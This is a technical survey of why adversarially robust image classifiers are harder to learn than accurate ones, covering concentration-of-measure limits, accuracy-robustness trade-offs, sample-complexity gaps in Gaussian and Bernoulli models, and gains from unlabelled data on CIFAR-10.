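# Is adversarial robustness intrinsically harder to learn than accuracy? Data and computation barriers to robust classifiers

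## What robust learning asks for, and four explanations of why it lags

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into "horse" or "ship", or files into "harmless" or "malicious". People usually judge it by its accuracy, which is how often it labels new inputs correctly. In 2013, separate papers by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with co-authors, showed that accurate classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount, often too small for a person to see. A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays correct when an adversary changes the input within stated limits.

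Robustness has lagged far behind accuracy. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at about 100%. Their own network, a record at the time, classified 74% of images correctly when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The gap might be a temporary failure of engineering, or it might be intrinsic, meaning that robust classifiers need more training examples than accurate ones, or more computation, or larger models, whatever the method.

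### Two kinds of error

A classifier h receives an input x whose correct label is y. The standard error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered example. The perturbation set of x contains x itself and the altered versions an adversary may choose from, often all points within distance ε of x. Distance is usually measured in ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate, or ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. The robust error of h is the probability that it mislabels at least one point in the perturbation set of a fresh example, so it is never below the standard error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

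Standard error and robust error can differ enormously, as in a data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). A coin toss sets the label to +1 or −1, and the input consists of 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. Now suppose an adversary can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the noise in each feature. If it moves them all by that amount against the label, the average centres on the wrong side of zero and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. Its standard error is therefore 0.13% and its robust error is 99.87%.

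### Examples, classes and algorithms

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to bring the error down to a target α, except with a small probability of failure δ. It depends on the richness of the class of classifiers the learner chooses from, which is usually measured by the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that answer "yes" inside one interval of the number line and "no" outside it have v = 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Halfspaces, the linear classifiers that label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, have v = d+1 in d dimensions. When the class contains a classifier without errors, ordinary learning takes (v + log(1/δ))/α examples, up to constant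 factors.

A robust learning problem is realizable when some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Agnostic learning doesn't assume this, and the learner must come close to the best robust error in the class. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of members.

The obvious procedure is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that RERM needs few examples when the class is finite. If one of N candidates has zero robust error, on the order of log(N)/α examples suffice for a fixed chance of success. Even 2^d candidates therefore need only about d/α examples, but trying them one by one is infeasible for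 d in the hundreds. A barrier is information-theoretic when there are too few examples to determine a good classifier, and computational when there are enough examples but no efficient algorithm can find the classifier they determine.

Nobody runs RERM exactly on neural networks. Even computing the robust accuracy of a given network is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes. In practice, researchers approximate RERM with adversarial training. For each training example, an attack searches the perturbation set for a point where the network does badly, and the training step then adjusts the weights to do better there. The usual attack takes ten gradient steps per image, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration then requires nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

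### The four explanations

Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data suffice, but the computation is intractable.
4. The right algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

For the second explanation, they cited a problem with two Gaussian classes in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the dimension. For the third, they constructed a problem that hides the difference between two classes in an unknown subspace. The fourth was the working assumption of everyone who designed defences, though the best defence at the time had a robust accuracy below 50% on CIFAR-10.

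Later in 2018, three of the same people identified a case the list had missed, in which a robust classifier exists, and may even be known, but takes too long to evaluate. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed amending the first explanation to "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists". Its example uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from truly random bits. One class consists of random strings of d bits, and the other of strings that the generator makes from seeds of d/2 bits. The generator can produce at most 2^(d/2) of the 2^d possible strings, so nearly every random string is far from all of its outputs. The rule "generated if close to an output, random otherwise" is therefore robust even to perturbations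 comparable in size to the inputs. But a fast algorithm for applying this rule could tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

### Does a robust classifier exist?

The argument for the first explanation rests on concentration of measure, a phenomenon of high-dimensional geometry. On an ordinary globe, extending a hemisphere past the equator by a tenth of the radius raises its share of the surface from 50% to about 55%. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, the same extension raises it to at least 99.6%. In general, extending a hemisphere by ε times the radius in d dimensions gives a share of at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2). *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) takes this bound from earlier mathematics. An isoperimetric inequality extends it to every region that covers at least half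 of the sphere, however jagged its edge.

Any classifier must assign at least one class no more than half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere covers at least half, so almost every point lies within ε of it, including almost every point assigned to that class. A random member of the class is therefore either already mislabelled or within ε of a point that the classifier assigns to another class, with probability at least 1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).

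The bound depends on V, the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. In the 1,001-dimensional case it becomes vacuous once V passes about 240, and real images are far from evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They also showed that higher dimension does not by itself make robustness harder. If every pixel of a handwritten digit is replaced by a b×b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation that defeats every classifier grows by the factor b, as does the size of the image. They proved a second theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but it is weak under ℓ∞, the norm most benchmarks use. At ε = 8/255 its simple form gives a negative probability even for evenly spread data. Some examples nearly attain the bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much. The paper ends by calling the question in its title "ill-posed",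 since the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the adversary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed data closer to real images. In their setup, each picture comes from drawing a random Gaussian vector of k hidden factors and passing it through a smooth generator, which moves the picture by at most L for every unit step in the factors. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian space then implies that a perturbation of ℓ2 size 2L can change any classifier's answer on more than 80% of pictures, provided no class takes up more than half of them. If the pictures are scaled to have the same typical size as the hidden vector, about √k, this perturbation is tiny relative to the picture when k is large and L is modest.

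With a generator of 100 hidden factors fitted to CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that perturbations of at most a tenth of the image's norm can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. An adversarially trained network in the same experiment was fooled by perturbations about a fiftieth of that size. The limit holds under the theorem's assumptions, but classifiers in 2018 were far below it, so something else was holding them back.

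Some results that sound similar are narrower. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies the task of telling two concentric spheres apart. Trained networks had adversarial examples almost everywhere, but Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that a rule that measures the length of the input solves the task robustly. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the same kind of geometry to prove that networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the proof doesn't cover trained networks.

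Whereas the inevitability theorems give conditions under which robustness is impossible, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) studied when it is possible in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must put nearly all of its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dε. (They call such data "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure in the space, a property that hurts robustness.) Conversely, if each class lies in its own region and the regions are separated by 2ε, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no algorithm for finding it.

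Whether the theorems apply to real images is an empirical question. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) made a first attempt to answer it and concluded that geometry could not be the sole cause of the vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate, finding that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 the geometry allows a classifier with a robust error of 6.3%, compared with 18.1% under the earlier method. Nobody knows whether a learner could find that classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) revised the estimate again by accounting for how much people disagree about each image's label, which the purely geometric estimates leave out.

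The other piece of evidence is that human vision copes with small perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the first explanation. Because people need only a glance, it is also evidence against the amended version. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that if people are robust, smooth generators with very many hidden factors are the wrong model of natural images. Human robustness has limits, though. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people succeed wherever the network did, they estimated that people would get about 90% of all attacked images right, well above the network's 74%. They attributed the other 10% to images that the attack had changed so much that the old label no longer fitted.

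### Must accuracy suffer?

A weaker version of the first explanation is that robust classifiers exist but cannot also be the most accurate ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for their data model, which adds a strong feature to the 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, and no ℓ∞ perturbation below 1 can change its prediction. To do better, it must use the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to small perturbations.

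In 5% of unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point to the right label. An adversary can make examples of the opposite label whose strong feature is right look exactly like these inputs by reversing their weak features. Examples whose strong feature is right make up the other 95% of the data. The classifier has to give both groups the same answer, so being right on one means being wrong on the other. Each percentage point of standard error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. In experiments, adversarial training on full datasets also lowered standard accuracy, but it raised standard accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on the handwritten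 digits of MNIST.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the model does not resemble real images. Its two classes overlap, and the proof needs an adversary strong enough to shift the weak features from one class to the other. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. If two classes lie more than 2ε apart, an adversary with radius ε cannot perturb an image from each class into the same image.

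| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four pass after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. This separation guarantees that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. One such classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest possible member. If the classes lie at least 2r apart and the adversary moves an input by less than r, the input stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

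This is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off on these benchmarks, but it has limits. The measurements cover finite samples, and the full distribution may contain rare pairs that are closer. ℓ∞ separation is also easy to satisfy, since two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much. Most importantly, the rule in the proof requires every possible image of each class, which no training set contains.

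The networks that Yang and colleagues trained show that last difficulty. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under their attack. Adversarial training gave 83.5% standard accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy. The same network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its own training images, so about half of its robustness was lost on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, barely changed the result for adversarial training, but it raised the best robust accuracy among the methods they compared from 48.6% to 52.3%. Four years later, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also concluded that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize.

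## Two Gaussian classes: one example for accuracy, many for robustness

Too little training data could explain why adversarially trained networks lose so much of their robustness on new images. The two-class Gaussian problem that Bubeck and colleagues cited shows that a shortage of data is enough to prevent robustness, at least in a simple model. The problem comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proved that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier even when every algorithm needs many more to learn a robust one, regardless of computing power.

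### The model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is y·θ* plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates, where θ* is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know. The two classes are therefore spherical Gaussians centred on θ* and −θ*. The vector θ* has length √d, so its typical coordinate has a size of about 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), which is much larger than 1 in high dimensions. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4.

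A robust classifier exists. Suppose every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. Someone who knew θ* could multiply each input coordinate by the matching entry of θ*, add up the results and predict the sign of the sum. The signal in this sum is d. An adversary with ε = 1/4 can remove a quarter of it, but the remaining three quarters are far larger than the noise. The only difficulty is learning θ* well enough from examples.

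### Why one example gives an accurate classifier

With one example (x₁, y₁), the learner can use w = y₁x₁ as its estimate of θ* and classify a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. This estimate is poor because w is mostly noise. But the noise in w is independent of the noise in the new input, so their products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. The signal contributes d to the inner product, while the noise contributes a random amount of order σ²√d. The signal is therefore larger if σ is at most a small enough constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that the standard error of this classifier is then at most 1%, with high probability over the draw of the example.

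### Why the averaged classifier needs about ε²√d examples for robustness

The adversary does the most damage by moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of the corresponding entry of w, which lowers the inner product by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Entries that are mostly noise do little harm on unaltered inputs because their contributions cancel, but under attack each of them lowers the inner product further.

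Averaging over more examples shrinks these entries. If w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples, the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ/√n. When this is well above 1, the entries have an average absolute value of about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack removes about 0.8εσd/√n from a signal of d. The classifier can be robust only if this loss is less than d, so n must exceed about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples must grow like ε²√d.

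By the theorem, this many examples are also enough. For σ up to d^(1/4)/32 and ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging 64ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. For smaller ε, one example is enough for robustness too.

### Why no other algorithm can do much better

The lower bound covers every function from training examples to classifiers, linear or not, so it also applies to learners that don't average the examples. Its four-step proof finds one shift of the data that makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only n examples.

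1. Draw θ* at random, with independent standard Gaussian entries, so that its length is close to √d. If an algorithm has a high expected robust error over this random choice, it has a high expected robust error for at least one particular θ*.

2. Ask what n examples reveal about θ*. Because the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, so is the posterior, meaning the distribution of θ* given the examples. Its mean is the average of the yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(σ²+n). Call this mean m. When n is much smaller than σ², the factor is close to zero and so are the entries of m.

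3. Consider a new example from the learner's position. Given the training data, a positive example follows a Gaussian distribution centred on m, and a negative one follows a Gaussian centred on −m with the same spread. If no entry of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes now have exactly the same distribution, centred on zero. Whatever fraction of this distribution a classifier labels +1, it gets that fraction of the negatives wrong and the remaining fraction of the positives wrong. These add up to 1, so its average error over the two equally likely classes is at least 1/2.

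4. Count the examples needed before some entry of m exceeds ε. Over the random draw, each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ²+n)), or roughly √n/σ. The largest of d such entries is below 2√(2 log d) standard deviations with probability at least 1 − 1/d. Hence if n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the last bound is a constant times ε²√d/log d, which matches the upper bound up to constants and the logarithmic factor. No such theorem could show an error above 1/2, because a classifier that always answers +1 is correct on half of the data under any perturbation.

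The shift depends on the training data but not on the classifier or the individual input, so the same perturbation works against every learner trained on those examples. Schmidt and colleagues connected this to transferability, the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. The lower bound also doesn't need an adversary who reacts to each input, because moving the two class means by at most ε per coordinate before the test would do equal damage.

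### How large is the gap in numbers?

Rates such as √d omit constants, so here is an exact calculation. Let the entries of θ* be ±1 and let ε = 0.25. The score of a new example is the inner product of w with yx. It is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ times the length of w. The standard error is the probability that the score is negative, and the robust error is the probability that it is below the amount the attack can remove.

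With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, training on one example gives an average score of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. A negative score is at least 3.9 standard deviations below the average, which happens about 0.004% of the time. The entries of w have an average absolute value of 4.07, so the attack removes 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,170. This slightly exceeds the average score, so the robust error is about 53%. With three examples, the average absolute value falls to 2.44 and the attack removes 6,100. The remaining 3,900 is 2.55 times the new standard deviation of 1,530, so the robust error is about 0.5%.

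Raising d to 100 million and σ to 50 keeps σ at half of d^(1/4). The table gives results for a typical draw of the training examples.

| d | σ | Training examples | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2 | below 0.0001% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 | below 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 50 | 1 | 0.003% | nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 50 | 100 | below 0.0001% | 75% |
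| 100 million | 50 | 120 | below 0.0001% | 0.2% |

In 100 million dimensions, a classifier trained on one example misclassifies about three in 100,000 unaltered inputs but practically all attacked ones. The averaged classifier needs about 120 examples to become robust. Few inputs have that many dimensions, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and with σ again at half of d^(1/4), two examples reduce the robust error to about 1%. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and seven examples are enough.

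The theorem guarantees an even smaller gap. For d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the bound ε²σ²/(8 log d) is 0.02 examples, so the theorem doesn't exclude robust learning from one example. For d = 100 million and σ = 50, the bound is 1.06. With the same numbers, the proof's exact expression, before the simplification in the fourth step, gives an expected robust error of at least 48% for any learner with four examples. With five examples, that lower bound drops to about 6%. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some learner other than averaging could succeed with far fewer than 120 examples.

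The gap is also widest when accuracy needs the fewest examples. As the noise σ grows beyond d^(1/4), the number of examples needed for accuracy grows in proportion to σ⁴/d, but the number at which the averaged classifier starts to withstand the attack grows only in proportion to σ². The gap therefore shrinks to little more than a constant factor once accuracy alone takes about as many examples as there are dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so the Gaussian model shows that a data barrier is possible but gives no reason to expect a large one there.

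Schmidt and colleagues gave two other reasons the bound might not hold for real images. The images might have less noise than the model assumes, or an algorithm might already have the right prior information about θ*. The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most values of θ*, so an algorithm that works only for the values that occur in practice could need fewer examples. Later work on the same model showed that the extra examples don't need labels.

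### Binary data, where a simple step removes the gap

The second model, the Bernoulli model, shows how much the form of the data matters. Here θ* and every input x are vectors of ±1 entries. Each coordinate of x equals the matching entry of yθ* with probability 1/2 + τ and its opposite otherwise. For τ of order d^(−1/4) or larger, one example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%. With d = 10,000, the proof requires τ to be about 0.12, so each coordinate matches yθ* only 62% of the time.

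A linear classifier has limited robustness here for the same reason as in the Gaussian model. Even the ideal one, with weights θ*, has an average signal of only 2τ per coordinate, and an adversary can remove ε per coordinate. It remains robust for ε below τ, but beyond 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of how much training data it had. For smaller ε, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do much better than guessing. This bound is at most of order √d/log d, because ε can be at most of order d^(−1/4) in this range, so it is less severe than it looks next to the Gaussian bound.

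A non-linear classifier can be robust without the extra examples. It first replaces each input coordinate with +1 if the coordinate is at least zero and with −1 otherwise, then classifies the result. Since the original coordinates were all ±1, no change smaller than 1 can move one across zero, so the thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error equal to its standard error, at most 1%, for any ε below 1. No similar method works in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear classifiers.

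So two data distributions that are equally easy for ordinary learning can differ by a factor of about √d in the number of examples that robust learning needs. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that this explained why many defences worked on MNIST's handwritten digits, where most pixels are almost fully black or white, but failed on colour photographs.

### Experiments on images

To see whether real images behave like either model, they trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. They used adversarial training with 20 gradient steps per image on MNIST and 10 on the other two, and tested every network against a 20-step attack.

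On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% on new images and not much higher on the training images. Schmidt and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10 a wide network fitted the training set completely even under attack, but its test accuracy was about 87% on unaltered images and 47% under attack. Optimization had therefore succeeded, but the network generalized poorly, mainly under attack.

They used this result to argue against the geometric explanation of Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem behind that explanation would hold even with unlimited training data, so it can't explain why a network is robust on its training images but not on new ones.

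The next experiment varied the amount of data. They trained networks with several perturbation radii on nested, class-balanced subsets of each training set. For every subset and test radius, they plotted the best accuracy any network achieved, since they were interested in the data and not in a particular model. The test radii went up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and up to 8 steps of the 255-step colour scale on CIFAR-10 and 4 steps on SVHN. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show the curves flattening, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

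These curves show that more data helped these networks under this training method, but not that every method would need more data, which the Gaussian theorem proves for its own model. The CIFAR-10 curves also stop at the full training set, so they don't measure how much robustness more images would add.

The thresholding experiment shows why the choice of network matters. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, which pass on only the part of a pixel's value above ε and above 1 − ε, respectively. The new network needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it was nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best networks of the time. The original network could have learned the same filters, but fixing them in advance supplied knowledge about the data that it would otherwise have had to learn from examples. On CIFAR-10, whose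 pixels take values across the whole range, the filters made no significant difference, as the Bernoulli model would suggest.

### Which distributions have a gap

The original theorems cover two specific models under ℓ∞ perturbations. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) extends the analysis to Gaussian classes with any covariance and to perturbation sets of almost any symmetric convex shape. The usual measure of difficulty for two Gaussian classes is the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between their means in units of the noise. The paper defines an adversarial version, the distance that remains after the adversary has pushed the means as close together as it can. If this ratio is s, the lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds s/2.

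Two problems with the same ordinary ratio can have very different adversarial ratios. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and the class means lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 6. The lowest possible standard error is then about one in a billion. If the mean is spread evenly, with 6/√d in each coordinate, an adversary with ε = 6/√d can move both means to the origin, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. If the whole mean lies in one coordinate, the same adversary can shorten it only from 6 to 6 − 6/√d, which has little effect when d is large.

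For large n, they showed that the best learner's robust error exceeds the lowest possible robust error by an amount on the order of exp(−s²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order terms in s. The lower bound uses a shift much like the one in the earlier proof. Since the adversary can always move the class means closer together, learning robustly is at least as hard as ordinary learning with those closer means.

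The same formula with the ordinary ratio gives the excess standard error. With noise of standard deviation 1, ℓ2 perturbations and means at distance M from the origin, the excess robust error is larger than the excess standard error by a factor of about exp(εM − ε²/2). This factor is bounded by a constant if ε is no more than about 1/M. It can grow polynomially with d if M is at least of order log d and ε at least of order (log d)/M, and exponentially if M is at least of order √d and ε at least of order d/M.

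Most of the gap in the exponential case arises because the best robust classifier makes more errors than the best standard one. The factor exp(−s²/8) is close to the lowest achievable robust error, so robust and standard learning both need on the order of d examples to come within a fixed percentage of their respective lowest errors.

Dan and colleagues also found that, with unlimited data, the averaged classifier converges to the best standard classifier, which may not be the best robust one. Their method estimates the mean and covariance, then subtracts from the mean the shift that the adversary would choose. For ℓ∞ perturbations and equal, independent noise, this shrinks every entry of the mean toward zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε to zero, so the classifier ignores any feature that the adversary can reverse. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, most of which the adversary could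 reverse, their method's excess error kept falling with more data, while that of the averaged classifier levelled off above zero.

A gap remains even when the best robust classifier makes no errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, proved this for distributions on which some halfspace has zero robust error. For every algorithm and every n, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same distribution, the max-margin classifier, the halfspace with the greatest distance to the nearest training examples, has standard error at most of order 1/n. The gap is a factor of d, compared with √d in the Gaussian model, and holds for every ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

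In the hard distributions, the two classes are so close that their perturbation sets nearly touch, and only one hyperplane fits between those sets. To find it, the learner must see examples near the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with d. Many hyperplanes separate the unperturbed classes, and any of them is good enough for standard accuracy.

If a hyperplane separates the two classes with a margin even after perturbation, robust error can be bounded without explicit dependence on the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with a simple form of adversarial training for linear classifiers. The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time, finds the worst perturbation of each, and adds the perturbed example times its label to the weight vector if the current classifier gets it wrong. With n examples, its expected robust error is at most of order (D/g)²/n,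 where g is the ℓ2 distance from the best hyperplane to the nearest perturbed point and D is the diameter of all the perturbed data. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, however, D can grow with the dimension d, because a perturbation set of radius ε has ℓ2 diameter 2ε√d.

Cullina and colleagues (2018) showed that halfspaces have VC dimension d + 1 for robust learning, just as they do for ordinary learning. This older result is compatible with the gap because it concerns the worst case over distributions, where both kinds of learning need on the order of d/α examples. The gap appears on distributions that are unusually easy for ordinary learning.

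The bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues requires a hyperplane that separates the classes with a margin on both sides, either for the original inputs or after a fixed non-linear transformation. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured in image datasets doesn't establish either condition, because it is based on distances between pairs of images.

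## CIFAR-10: what unlabeled images, generated images and compute have bought

The lower bound for two Gaussian classes applies to the total number of training examples, most of which don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a learner with just enough labelled examples for an accurate classifier can get a robust one by adding unlabelled examples. This matters in practice because photographs are easy to collect from the web, while labelling them takes human work.

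### Self-training closes the Gaussian gap

Their method is called self-training and has three steps:

1. Train the averaged classifier on the labelled examples. This first classifier is accurate but not robust.
2. Use the first classifier to assign a "pseudo-label" to every unlabelled example.
3. Train the averaged classifier again, on the unlabelled examples and their pseudo-labels. This gives the final classifier.

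In the earlier case with 100 million dimensions, one labelled example gives a standard error of 0.003%, but robustness takes about 120. If the learner has one labelled example and 120 unlabelled ones, the first classifier has about a 0.4% chance of mislabelling at least one of the 120, so the final classifier is almost always the one that 120 labelled examples would have given.

Self-training also works when the pseudo-labels are much worse than this. If a fraction p of them is right, the correct ones contribute θ* to the average and the wrong ones contribute −θ*, which leaves a signal of (2p − 1)θ*. The noise largely cancels as the number of examples grows, so the learner can make up for a weaker signal with more examples. The proof requires 2p − 1 to be at least 1/6, so at least about 58% of the pseudo-labels must be right.

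The theorem assumes a noise level at which n₀ labelled examples give an expected standard error of at most 1/3. At this noise level, about 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. Self-training achieves the same error with n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones. That is 72 times as many examples as training on labelled data alone requires, but this factor doesn't grow with the dimension d, whereas the saving in labels does.

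Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved a similar theorem, showing that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also reached this conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

Uesato and colleagues explained why labels matter so little. A classifier makes a robust error if it mislabels the unaltered input, or if it labels that input correctly but changes its answer somewhere in the perturbation set. Detecting the first kind requires a label, but detecting the second only requires comparing the classifier's own answers. On CIFAR-10, most robust errors are of the second kind. One early adversarially trained network had 87% standard accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, so 13 points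 of its robust error came from mislabelled images and 41 from answers that changed under perturbation.

### Half a million extra photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches. To find more images like those in CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used its scores to pick 50,000 new images per class, leaving out any close to test images. They then used an ordinarily trained network to pseudo-label these 500,000 images, and adversarially trained a second network of the same design on the original and new images together.

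Training used TRADES, an objective that balances standard accuracy against stability under attack, and the result was 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% standard accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best earlier network trained with TRADES reached 55.4% and 84.9%. The same 500,000 images raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and left it with no robustness. The extra images therefore improved robustness far more than accuracy, as the Gaussian model would predict.

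An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, making a network look more robust than it is. Carmon and colleagues therefore also tested a method with a mathematical guarantee, in which the classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns its most common prediction. At the smaller radius of 2/255, the extra images raised the guaranteed robust accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

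They measured the value of labels on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. At ε = 4/255, adversarial training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the additional images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and including the labels raised it to 86.4%, so almost the whole gain came from the images.

Uesato and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 when they hid most of the labels. With 4,000 labelled images alone, the best existing method had 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the labels were available. Robust accuracy barely changed when they raised the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 7% to 23%, whereas an ordinary network trained on similar pseudo-labels lost nearly 0.8 points of standard accuracy for every additional point of label error.

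### When more images hurt

The content of the extra images matters more than their labels. Uesato and colleagues also drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, but they ranked candidates by the confidence of a network trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 200,000 added images, robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 53.4%, slightly above the 52.6% of the best earlier network. With 500,000, it fell to 49.0%, and standard accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attributed the decline to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues gained from adding 500,000 images, perhaps because their selection network had a class for images outside the ten, although the two training procedures also differed.

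For the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training still works when only a fraction of the unlabelled examples carries any signal and the rest is pure noise. However, if half of the examples are relevant, it needs twice as many relevant examples as it would if all of them were, and so four times as many in total.

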